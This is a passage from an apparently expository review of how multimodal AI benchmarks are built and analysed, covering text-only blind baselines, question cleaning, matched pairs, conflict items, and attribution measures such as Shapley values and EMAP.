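The radiologists in this comparison were three residents, doctors still in specialist training. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave them 200 cases, on which the residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. MedGemma, a medical model from Google that does receive the images, scored 83.8% on the same cases. Pal and colleagues called this the first time an AI system had consistently exceeded experts at reading chest X-rays. The text-only result makes it hard to know what MedGemma's lead meant.

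The cues seem to have come from the way Pal and colleagues built the test. GPT-4o turned each written radiology report into bullet points, then into questions with one right and three wrong options, without access to the X-rays. They had radiologists review samples and screened the questions for format, medical accuracy and near-duplicates, but none of the checks they describe involved testing a model on the questions without the images. A model that trains on 100,000 such questions can learn which findings are usually the right answer, and perhaps how GPT-4o tends to phrase a wrong option.

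Burgess and colleagues measured the same problem while building MicroVQA. Biologists wrote the original questions and answers about microscope images. When a language model converted these into multiple-choice questions in the usual way, GPT-4o could answer 93% of them without the image. The right option was about twice as long as the wrong ones, some questions revealed what the image showed, and some wrong options were implausible to anyone who knew biology. With a better prompt, the right option was only slightly longer, but many cues to the answer remained. OpenAI's o1 scored 81.6% on that version and 52.8% after Burgess and colleagues rewrote the questions to remove these cues. The images were the same in both versions, so much of the earlier score must have depended on the wording.

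The text-only result shows that a model can reach a top score on ReXVQA from the text alone, at least if it has trained on similar questions. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The caption-only classifier's strong result on PragMatch supports a similar conclusion about that dataset.

This result doesn't prove that MedGemma or any other model on the list ignored the X-rays. Those models may never have seen 100,000 questions in GPT-4o's style, so they may not have learned the cues. MedGemma could have reached its 83% by using the images, the text or both, and only an ablation of MedGemma itself would tell. The result also doesn't show that the residents were bad at their job, because they had no chance to learn the patterns in the questions.

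To measure what the X-rays add, researchers would have to train a second model on the same 100,000 questions with the images included. If it did no better than the text-only model, either the X-rays held nothing useful beyond the text or the model didn't learn to use them.

### B-Clean: dropping the questions that models answer blind

If a test contains questions that models can answer without the image, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this that they call B-Clean:

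1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them got right.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the test's training set and the deleted questions, and delete what it gets right too.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without the optional third step. This removed about three quarters of each test. The arrows show how accuracy with images changed from the full test to the cleaned one.

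| Test | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Much of this deletion would happen even on a perfect test. Imagine 1,730 four-option questions with no cues in the text, and three models that guess independently. The probability that all three miss a given question is $(3/4)^3$, or 42%, so B-Clean would delete the other 58% because at least one model guessed correctly. The real figure for MMMU-Pro was 75.3%, which is higher than guessing alone would give but does not mean that three quarters of the questions were faulty.

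The problem grows with the number of models. With ten guessers instead of three, only 97 of the 1,730 questions would remain. Deleting good questions at random doesn't bias the comparison, but it makes the scores much less precise.

The counts also allow a rough check on whether the three models succeeded on the same questions. If their blind successes had been unrelated, B-Clean would have deleted about 85% of MMMU-Pro, given how many questions each model got right. It deleted 75%, so the successes overlapped more than chance would predict, as expected if some questions contained cues that all three models could use.

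If the models' successes on MicroVQA had been unrelated, 79% of the questions would have been deleted. The actual figure was 77%, so the successes overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. Perhaps the models could rule out two or three options on most questions and then had to guess among the rest. In that case the deleted questions were not much different from the others, and a second blind run would have deleted a different set.

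The ranking of the models changed on two of the three tests, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that blind answering had distorted the original rankings. Both changes are between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the margins are so small that luck could easily account for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about five questions out of 428 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 leads by about ten out of 514 on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, after trailing by 0.4 points on the full test.

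The cleaned scores also can't be compared with those of a model that wasn't part of the procedure, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. If Claude Opus 4.5 took the cleaned test, it would still face any questions that it alone could answer blind, while the questions the other three models could answer blind would have been removed.

### Why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA

GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the remaining 240 MicroVQA questions correctly, while random guessing would get about 50. A model that is given the image shouldn't do worse than random guessing, so the score needs an explanation.

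The most likely reason is how the questions were selected. B-Clean deletes every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image, which leaves only questions where its guess from the text was wrong. If it cannot make out what the image shows, it will probably fall back on the text and give the same wrong answer. A model that ignored the images would score zero on the cleaned test if it always repeated its text-only answers, and about 22% if it made a new random guess each time. GPT-5.1 scored between these two values.

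The construction of MicroVQA makes this worse. To remove cues in the text, Burgess and colleagues had a language model answer each question without the image and explain how. A second model then rewrote the question and the wrong options so that the same strategy would fail. They repeated this until GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got the question wrong without the image. If the models never both failed on a question, they kept its earlier version. This process tends to produce wrong options that a model is likely to choose when reasoning from the text. B-Clean then keeps the questions that three newer models also get wrong without the image.

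Some of the remaining questions may also be very hard to answer from the image. When biologists examined 30 wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they attributed half mainly to misreading the image. The biologists who tried other people's questions scored 50.3%, though they had only three minutes for each and many questions were outside their specialty. A few answer keys may also be wrong. Cleaning would tend to miss these errors, because a model would have to give the same wrong answer as the key for the question to be deleted. There shouldn't be many, since each question's author checked the final version.

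Microscope images do seem to help GPT-5.1, but B-Clean discarded most of the evidence for this. By the published figures, GPT-5.1 got about 641 of the original 1,042 questions right with the images and 456 without, a net gain of 185. Only 37 of those 185 are in the cleaned test. The other 148 come from 346 questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the images but one of the Gemini models got right without them. With the images, GPT-5.1 got at least 43% of those questions right, about twice the guessing rate.

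GPT-5.1's 15.4% is its score on the 240 questions that had been most misleading for three models, so it doesn't measure the model's microscope vision with the text cues removed. Comparing its wrong answers on those questions with its blind answers would show how often it repeated its blind answer, but nobody has published that comparison.

### Running the blind test more than once

Repeated blind runs can separate questions whose text gives away the answer from lucky guesses, which a single run cannot do. Suppose a model has a blind accuracy of 10% on each of two tests. In the first, a tenth of the questions contain a giveaway, and the model gets those right every time. In the second, no question contains a giveaway, and the model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer correctly. Over three runs, the model will get 10% of the first test right all three times, but on average only 0.1% of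 the second.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* with the images and clips and 6.6% without them. Its mirage score, the second figure divided by the first, is only 12%. In Guo and colleagues' three runs without the images and clips, it got 67 of the 522 questions right at least once but only four right every time.

Guo and colleagues attribute the blind successes to guessing, mostly on questions with two possible answers. One was whether a rower had passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind" at first, then changed its answer on both later attempts. The counts fit this explanation. Of the two-way questions that a coin flipper gets right at least once in three tries, about one in seven will be right all three times. If all 67 questions had been coin flips, about ten would have come out right every time. Only four did, so there is no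 sign of a group of questions that the model could reliably answer from the text.

Several differences between the tests could explain the large contrast with MMMU-Pro. People wrote these questions from scratch for particular images and clips, and reviewers accepted only 15% of the drafts. The models had to answer in their own words, so they couldn't eliminate options. The instruction not to guess may also have lowered GPT-6 Astra's blind score. But even if the true blind score were twice as high, the images and clips would still account for most of the 53.6%. Whether a model scores well blind depends on the test, and careful writing and review can apparently prevent it.

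Repeated runs would also improve B-Clean. If the procedure deleted a question only when some model answered it correctly in each of three blind runs, three models guessing independently would remove about 5% of four-option questions instead of 58%. Zuo and colleagues used a similar rule when they built MedXpertQA, but to remove easy questions. They dropped a question if any of several weaker models answered it correctly on all four attempts.

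The 5% figure assumes that a guessing model guesses independently on each run. Many models pick one option more often than the others, and a model that always picks "B" will be right on every run whenever "B" is the answer. Changing the order of the options between runs, as Kołos and colleagues did for their questions about Poland, also removes that kind of luck.

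## How to build items whose answer depends on the second input

Blind runs, in which the model is not given the image, often show that a test's questions can be answered without it. A researcher writing a new test can prevent this by pairing items so that no guess based on one input alone is right on both, or by choosing items in which one input suggests the wrong answer.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two items that differ in one controlled respect that changes the right answer. Usually the question stays the same and one fact in the image changes. Ye and colleagues wrote a program that draws labelled points on a coordinate plot, then redraws the plot with one point moved. For one of their questions, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first plot that point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second plot K8 is still the lowest point but has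 moved to (6, −1), so the answer is 6.

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b},$$

where $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model answers the first item of pair $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $C_{j,b}$ is the same for the second item. Suppose a model ignores the plot and always gives the same answer to the same question. If it answers −1, it is right about the first plot and wrong about the second, and $1 \times 0 = 0$. If it answers 6, the product is $0 \times 1$, and any other answer gives $0 \times 0$. Its paired accuracy is zero, even though it could get half of the single items right.

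On a pair of yes-or-no items with opposite correct answers, a model that flips a coin for each item gets both right 25% of the time. A model that says "yes" with probability $p$ whatever the image shows gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 9% at $p = 0.9$, while accuracy on single items stays at 50% for every $p$. A paired accuracy below 25% can therefore simply mean that the model gives one answer more often than the other.

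Paired accuracy also penalizes mistakes more heavily in models that use the image. A model that gets 75% of single items right has a paired accuracy of 75% if its errors come two to a pair, and 50% if every error falls in a different pair. The two scores aren't comparable, so a report should give both.

The image can still differ in ways the researcher didn't intend, or the model may be able to get the answer from something other than the image. Ye and colleagues checked whether simple classifiers could distinguish original plots from altered ones, and whether captions written without knowledge of the question contained enough to answer it. Neither was true of the plots with 20 points. The researchers also included pairs in which the plot changes but the answer doesn't, such as when a point other than K8 moves. These pairs catch a model that changes its answer whenever the plot looks different.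 A model that ignores the plot can also pass them, so they need a separate score.

The same plots can show which part of a task a model finds hard. A model can depend on the image and still be poor at finding the relevant part of it. Ye and colleagues asked for a point's coordinate, identifying the point with an arrow, by name only, or only by a description such as "the lowest point". On plots with 20 points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 61% of the time with the arrow and 62% with the name, but only 42.5% when it had to find the point from the description.

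### Two photographs and two questions

Keeping the question fixed prevents a model from answering from the question alone, but the model may still answer from the picture alone. Models often did this on the multiple-choice questions about Poland when Kołos and colleagues removed the question. *NaturalBench* (2024), an earlier test, guards against both. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and the answers swap between the photographs, as in the weather puzzle. One photograph might show a dog running and the other a dog asleep, with the questions "Is the dog running?" and "Is the dog asleep?"

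The researchers searched a captioned collection for pairs of photographs that two image-matching models confused, matching one photograph's caption to the other photograph. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the two captions. Two people answered each question for each photograph, and a question stayed in the test only if they agreed on the right answer. Because the photographs are real, a model can't pick up traces of editing. But the photographs in a pair differ in many details besides the one being tested, so they match less closely than the coordinate plots do.

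The test gives credit at three levels:

| Score | What the model must get right | Coin flips score |
|---|---|---|
| Question accuracy | One question for both photographs | 25% |
| Image accuracy | Both questions for one photograph | 25% |
| Group accuracy | All four combinations | 6.25% |

As in that puzzle, an additive model cannot get all four combinations right, so its group accuracy is zero. Group accuracy therefore directly tests whether a model combines its inputs, but only when those inputs are a question and a picture. Understanding a sarcastic caption beside a picture takes more than that, and PragMatch applies paired scoring to such captions.

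The design worked as intended. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the photographs, and it did no better than chance on the other half, whereas the same training on older tests raised its score well above chance. People scored above 90%, while GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, was more than 50 points behind.

### MR-Bench: clips in which the words or the face mislead

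It is easy to move a point on a plot but hard to change a speaker's expression in a real video while keeping everything else the same. For natural speech, researchers more often look for conflict items, in which one input suggests the wrong answer and another the right one. Wang and colleagues collected 900 of them in MR-Bench, drawing on seven datasets in English and Chinese that include sarcastic remarks, group conversations and acted dialogues. They worked in three steps:

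1. **Mining.** They looked for clips in which one channel disagreed with the known sentiment of the clip. Some datasets had human labels for the words, voice and face separately. For others, the researchers used models that received only one kind of input, or existing labels for the stated and the implied emotion. This gave 2,040 candidates, including some control clips without a conflict.
2. **Screening.** Four text-only language models judged each transcript. A clip with misleading words stayed only if at least three of them got the sentiment wrong, and a clip with a misleading face or gesture stayed only if at least three got it right. This left 1,337 clips.
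3. **Human checking.** Three annotators judged each clip from the transcript, then from the muted video, then in full. A clip stayed if most of them recovered the right sentiment from the full clip and the wrong one from the misleading channel.

The final set has 620 clips whose words mislead and 280 whose face or gesture misleads. The question is always whether the speaker's overall sentiment is positive or negative, so task complexity cannot explain a model's failure. The annotators read the transcript before watching the muted video, so the video could not affect how they read the words. But they already knew the words when they judged the video, which makes the selection of misleading faces slightly less reliable.

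Models not trained for this task solved 5.5–32.7% of the clips with misleading words and 89.6–99.3% of the clips with misleading faces or gestures. Random guessing would solve 50% of either group. The scores far below 50% on the clips with misleading words mean that the models systematically gave the answer the words suggested.

### Why the score on misleading words is not enough

A model could score well on the 620 clips in this half of the test without watching or listening to them, by assuming that every speaker was sarcastic. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that received only the transcripts, solved 34 of the clips. When Wang and colleagues reversed its answers, turning every "positive" into "negative" and vice versa, 94.4% were correct.

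The other 280 clips expose that trick, since the reversed answers are correct for only 0.7% of them. But even the two scores together can mislead, because always answering "negative" is correct for 61.9% of the first group and 83.6% of the second, an average of 73%. None of the untrained models reaches that average, although the constant answer uses no input. Pairs of clips with the same words spoken once sincerely and once sarcastically would solve both problems, but natural clips rarely come in such pairs.

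The low scores of text-only models are also partly a result of the screening. A clip with misleading words was kept only if most of the four text-only models misread it, and Qwen2.5-7B was one of the four. This screening removed 676 of the 1,474 candidates with misleading words. In a first version of the test, Wang and colleagues had screened clips with a single model of their own, and a 7-billion-parameter language model could solve 45% of the English candidates from the words. So the 5.5% reflects how strict the selection was, and is almost no evidence of how often words mislead in ordinary speech.

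### The same model with and without the transcript

Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence by showing each of three vision-language models the same clips twice, once as muted video alone and once with the transcript added.

| Model | Misleading words: muted video | Misleading words: with transcript | Misleading face: muted video | Misleading face: with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1% | 13.2% | 42.5% | 99.3% |
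| InternVL3-8B | 67.7% | 21.6% | 60.7% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.9% | 15.8% | 40.7% | 98.2% |

Adding the transcript lowered the models' scores by 46 to 53 points on the clips with misleading words. Nothing else about the clips changed, so the transcript must have caused the drop. The selection of clips does affect the size of the drop, because on ordinary clips, where the words are mostly right, a transcript would help more often than it hurt.

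The muted-video scores are close to the 61.9% that always answering "negative" would get, but InternVL3, at least, was probably not just defaulting to "negative". On the 281 clips from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues, the labels are split almost evenly, and always answering "negative" would get 51%. InternVL3 scored 73% on these clips from the muted video, so it evidently used some information in the video, but its score fell to 22% when it also had the transcript.

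Sound can have the same effect, because a soundtrack also carries the words. On clips with misleading words, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 53.9% right with the video muted and 28.7% with the sound on. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a model they trained on sentiment data to combine text, sound and video. On conflict cases from four of the datasets, it was right 17–59% of the time with all its inputs and 63–87% with the text removed.

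### How position, legibility and wording change the result

A model may follow the text because of where it appears in the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, tested this by pairing images and speech recordings with false descriptions. Each prompt began with an instruction to answer from the image or recording and ended with the question. Between them, the researchers changed only whether the description came before or after the image or recording. Given the image or recording alone, the six open models answered correctly 88–99% of the time. Adding the false description lowered accuracy in both orders, but for every model and dataset, accuracy was 10 to 28 points higher when the image or recording came second. Idefics3-8B, for example, gave the image's answer to 66.9% of one set of questions when the image came first and 95.0% when it came last.

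*Words or Vision* had reported the opposite for one model, which followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues traced the difference to the instructions, which had moved together with the text in that study. They reran the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 807 questions. Moving the image to the end lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 percentage points in the original layout, but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions stayed at the start. A conflict test should therefore run both orders and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues describe only one prompt layout for MR-Bench, so position may account for some of the 46 to 53 points, though probably not all if the largest effect of position is close to 28 points.

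The outcome also depends on how easy each source is to read. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL images with text that contradicted them. With the image alone, the model was right 85.4% of the time. With both, it gave the image's answer 47.3% of the time and the text's answer 42.2%. When the researchers blurred the images most heavily, the model could still answer 65.1% of the questions from the image alone, but it gave the image's answer only 3.2% of the time when the contradicting text was present. Blurring lowered image-only accuracy by about 20 percentage points, yet the model almost stopped giving the image's answer when the text disagreed, so a result for sharp photographs may not hold for blurry ones.

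Researchers should test a model on each source alone before testing it on items where the two conflict. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) includes this check. The models favoured the intended answer on 92–96% of items when given only the text, and on 69–91% when given only the image. A model that misreads three images in ten will often give the text's answer on those items even if it has no preference for text.

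The wording of the false text can matter even more. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) used 499 pictures of strange scenes, each with a sentence by Gemini 3 Flash that described what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with the picture alone and 7.9% with the false sentence added. When GPT-4o wrote new sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. The researchers would have drawn a very different conclusion about GPT-5.1 if they had used only one writer.

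Some models in this test did better with the false sentence than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.3% to 66.7%. This may be partly because the prompt with the sentence also included an instruction to prioritize the image, which the picture-only prompt lacked. The false sentence may also have indicated which detail of the picture was in dispute. These gains are therefore not evidence that false text is good for a model.

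### Conflicts that the image wins

Most of these results suggest that models tend to favor text, but several tests of newer models suggest the opposite. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. Each of its 1,000 items combined an unrelated text, image and sound, such as a sentence about a bird, a picture of a guitar and the noise of an engine, and the model had to choose what the item was mainly about. Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of items and the text in 7%, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the image in 82%. When the items contained only text and an image, all ten models chose the image more often.

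This doesn't contradict MR-Bench, because Yan and colleagues measured a preference. An item made of a guitar picture and one short sentence about a bird has no correct answer, and it is reasonable to say that it is mainly about the guitar. MR-Bench items do have a right answer, and although the speaker's words bear directly on it, a model that follows them answers incorrectly.

Models can also favor the image when it contains only text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture about nine times as often as the text when the picture came first, and twelve times as often when it came last. (These ratios are derived from the gaps the paper reports.) GPT-5.4 followed the two almost equally often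 when the picture came first, but followed the picture more than four times as often as the text when the picture came last. Eight of the 13 models changed their preferred input when the order changed.

On a second dataset, whose passages were nearly identical except for the answer, Claude followed the picture only 1.1 to 1.5 times as often as the text. These figures show that presenting a passage as a picture or as text can change the answer, even when a person can read both equally well. No single figure is enough to conclude that Claude "trusts images".

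In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) created the conflict within the image by changing the text on signs. They asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to locate 5,111 photographs and street views on a map. Each scene had five versions: the original, one with the selected sign text removed, and three in which an image editor had replaced it with text that fitted the place, unrelated text, or the name of a place on another continent.

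The false place names raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km, but only 6.5–20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, landed within 50 km of the false place. More often, the sign made the guess worse without bringing it that close to the false place. Compared with a blank sign, fitting text reduced the average error by 379 km, unrelated text increased it by 959 km and a false place name increased it by 1,577 km. The unrelated text is not quite a neutral control, because the researchers wrote it in a different language or script, which is itself a clue to location. All 20 models did better with the original signs than with blank ones, so reading signs is normally a good strategy.

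None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out later in 2026. The winner varies so much between models only months apart that it would be risky to assume the newest ones behave the same way.

### Sound usually loses

The results for sound are more consistent. In the three-way test by Yan and colleagues, every model chose the sound in fewer than 21% of items. When the choice was between sound and only one other input, models favored the other input, whether it was text or an image. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that models tended to describe what was visible even when the instruction asked about the sound.

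*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings whose sound conflicts with the words spoken in them. For example, a cheerful voice might read a sad sentence. The question asks about the emotional tone of the voice, so there is only one right answer. Seven audio models answered in their own words. The best was right 14.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2.7%, while guessing among the four emotions would get 25%. As with MR-Bench, scores this far below chance mean that the models were mostly reporting the emotion of the words.

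The models did use some information from the recordings. When the words suggested a different speaker, as when a young boy's voice said something typical of an elderly woman, five of the seven models correctly identified the speaker's age or sex in 38–73% of cases. Voice and words conflict in both tests, so a general preference for words can't be the whole explanation. Age and sex may be easier to hear than emotion, which would fit the finding that models favor text over a blurred image.

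### Conflicts that nobody points out

Most conflict tests ask about the disputed point, which shows the model where to look. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, did not give this hint. They took 31 scientific manuscripts in which a peer reviewer had found a contradiction between a figure or table and the text, and asked six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review the complete papers. The prompt did not mention an error. About 61% of the 1,445 reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but two grading models judged that only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The true rate is probably lower, since human auditors who checked reviews the graders had accepted confirmed only 10 of the 19 they could decide.

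In a separate run, naming the figure without saying anything was wrong with it raised the rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. An instruction to check the paper for contradictions did not help. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding which figure to compare with the text, a step that a test item with one image and one question skips. A model that does well on matched pairs and conflict items can use the second input when the question requires it, but it may not check one input against the other unprompted.

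## How to measure what each input and their combination contribute

Researchers who work with an existing test usually remove one input at a time, which can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model has to decide whether it is raining from a photograph of heavy rain and the caption "It's pouring". Either input alone gives the answer, so removing just one doesn't change the score. The model therefore appears to need neither input, although it would have to guess if both were missing.

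The weather puzzle causes the opposite error. A model that solves it scores 100% with both inputs and 50% if either is missing. The two losses add up to 100 points, but the two inputs together raise the score only 50 points above guessing.

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) add two objections to any measure based on accuracy. First, a model that misreads a picture and answers wrongly has still used the picture, but removing it may only replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Second, when the task is to decide whether a caption fits a picture, the correct answer can stay the same after the picture is removed. If the caption is about a cat and the picture shows a dog, "no" is correct with or without the picture. A model that answers "no" both times shows no change in accuracy, even if its first answer depended on the picture.

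### Running the test four ways

A simple improvement is to score the model with both inputs, with each one alone and with neither. If $v$ is the accuracy in each run, the interaction term is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text}) - v(\text{image}) + v(\text{none}).$$

This is how much the two inputs together improve on guessing, minus how much each improves on it alone. The table shows this measure for a perfect model on the weather puzzle and two other yes-or-no tests. In the split test, half the questions are about the caption and half about the picture. In the rain test, the caption and picture always give the same answer.

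| | Weather puzzle | Split test | Rain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Caption only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Picture only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss from removing either one | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Interaction term | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

A positive term means the inputs contribute more together than separately, and a negative one usually means they overlap. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses the same difference to study models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, averaging it over different sets of other available inputs. The paper notes that a negative value can also mean that one input suppresses the other.

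When $v$ is accuracy, the interaction term can be positive even if the model's inputs never interact. The additive weather model described earlier gave "lovely" −1, "awful" +1, the sunny picture 0 and the stormy picture +2, and called any positive total sarcastic. It gets three of the four items right with both inputs. If a missing input counts as zero, it gets two right with the caption alone, two with the picture alone and two with neither. Its interaction term is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.25.

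The false interaction arises when the model turns a graded total into a yes or no, so computing the interaction term from the totals removes it. For "Lovely weather" with the stormy picture, the totals are +1 with both inputs, −1 with the caption alone, +2 with the picture alone and 0 with neither, so the term is 1 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = 0. Researchers should therefore compute the term from the model's scores where they can get them, and be suspicious of a modest positive value based on accuracy.

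### Shapley shares

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the inputs are the players. With two inputs, the value of the text is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when the image is already there:

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{text}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image})\big].$$

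In the weather puzzle, the caption adds nothing when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. In the rain test, it adds 0.5 when first and nothing when second, which again gives 0.25. In the split test, it adds 0.25 either way. The picture also gets 0.25 in every case. Shapley values correctly divide the 0.5 that the inputs contribute, but they don't distinguish a model that must combine its inputs from one that could use either alone.

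MM-SHAP applies the idea to a model's output score instead of its accuracy, and its players are the individual text tokens and patches of the image. For $n$ players, the value of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other players. Parcalabescu and Frank hide a text token behind a mask symbol and black out an image patch. They then add up the sizes of the values for each input, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and report the text's share:

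$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}.$$

Forty players have about a trillion possible subsets, so the researchers sample $2p+1$ of them, where $p$ is the number of players. That is 81 runs of the model for a typical caption and picture. On an older graphics card, one item took 2 to 15 seconds, depending on the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six earlier-generation models on captions in which one phrase might be wrong. The text's share averaged 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF, so the models didn't all rely more on the same input. The share could also stay almost the same while accuracy changed a lot. When the wrong captions in a counting test contained small numbers, which models tend to prefer, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but the text's share only moved from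 47.3% to 46.4%.

A share near 50% doesn't show that the model combined its inputs, as the three small tests illustrate. The share also ignores the sign of each contribution, so a word that pushes the model towards the wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right answer. Without signs, sampling errors can't cancel out, so tokens that do nothing will still appear to contribute a little.

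Later methods also measure the interaction between inputs. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes an interaction value for every pair of an image patch and a text token, so a researcher could check whether the word "lovely" interacts with the storm clouds in the image. *MSCR* (2026) proposes a way of training models to use their inputs more evenly, and reports the percentage of a model's output behaviour that comes from interactions. The training raised that percentage in all three of its settings. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean better answers, because an interaction can also make an answer worse.

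### EMAP: a model with its interactions removed

Hessel and Lee designed empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP) to test whether a model's accuracy comes from interactions between its inputs. EMAP replaces the model's scores with the closest scores that an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input, could give. If accuracy does not fall, interactions were not responsible for it.

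The procedure takes $N$ items, each with a text $t_i$ and an image $v_i$. The researcher runs the model on every text with every image, including pairs that don't belong together, and computes

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k).$$

The first average is the text's average score across all images, and the second is the image's average score across all texts. The last is the overall average, which is subtracted because it would otherwise count twice. One equation in the paper prints a plus sign before this term, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores have a lower squared error against the original scores over all the pairs.

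Suppose a perfect model gives the sarcastic items in the weather puzzle a score of +1 and the sincere ones −1. "Lovely weather" gets −1 with the sunny picture and +1 with the stormy one, an average of 0. The scores for "Awful weather", for each picture and for the whole table also average 0. EMAP therefore gives all four items a score of 0, so the model's accuracy can be no better than 50%. EMAP doesn't change the scores of the additive model that gets three items right. It therefore shows that this model's 75% accuracy is additive, which the interaction term based on accuracy did not.

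On Hessel and Lee's larger version of the puzzle, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. They then applied it to LXMERT on two sets of questions about photographs, where accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on the rebalanced visual question answering data and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, respectively. The interactions clearly helped LXMERT, but much of its accuracy didn't depend on them.

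The results differed for seven tasks based on social media posts, such as predicting a post's sentiment or popularity. Models that could combine text and image sometimes beat additive ones on these tasks, but they usually kept their advantage after EMAP removed the interactions. A more elaborate model can therefore score higher by processing each input better, so its higher score is poor evidence that it combines them. Hessel and Lee don't conclude that the posts contain no useful interactions, since better models might find some.

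EMAP needs $N^2$ runs, or 250,000 for 500 items. For large tests, Hessel and Lee recommend repeating EMAP on random samples of about 500 items. Researchers seem to have rarely used it on the large models of 2025 and 2026, and the number of runs is probably not the only reason. EMAP needs a score for every answer, and the answers must mean the same thing throughout the test. In a multiple-choice test, option B might be "kidney" in one question and "heart" in the next, so averaging an image's score for B over many questions is meaningless. Sarcasm detection doesn't have this problem because the labels never change. A researcher with an open model could use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the scores.

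### Information that is shared, unique or only in the combination

Partial information decomposition measures information about the answer in bits and divides it into four parts. In the version that Liang and colleagues adapted for multimodal data, with inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ and answer $Y$,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Redundancy $R$ is information that both inputs carry, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are information found only in the first and only in the second input, and synergy $S$ is information that appears only when the two are together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) illustrates redundancy with someone who smiles while telling an obvious joke, where the words and the smile both signal humour. Its example of synergy is sarcasm, which is conveyed by a clash between words and manner.

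To define synergy precisely, imagine changing how the two inputs occur together while leaving each one's own relationship with the answer untouched. Some arrangements leave less total information than others. Synergy is the gap between the real total and the smallest possible one:

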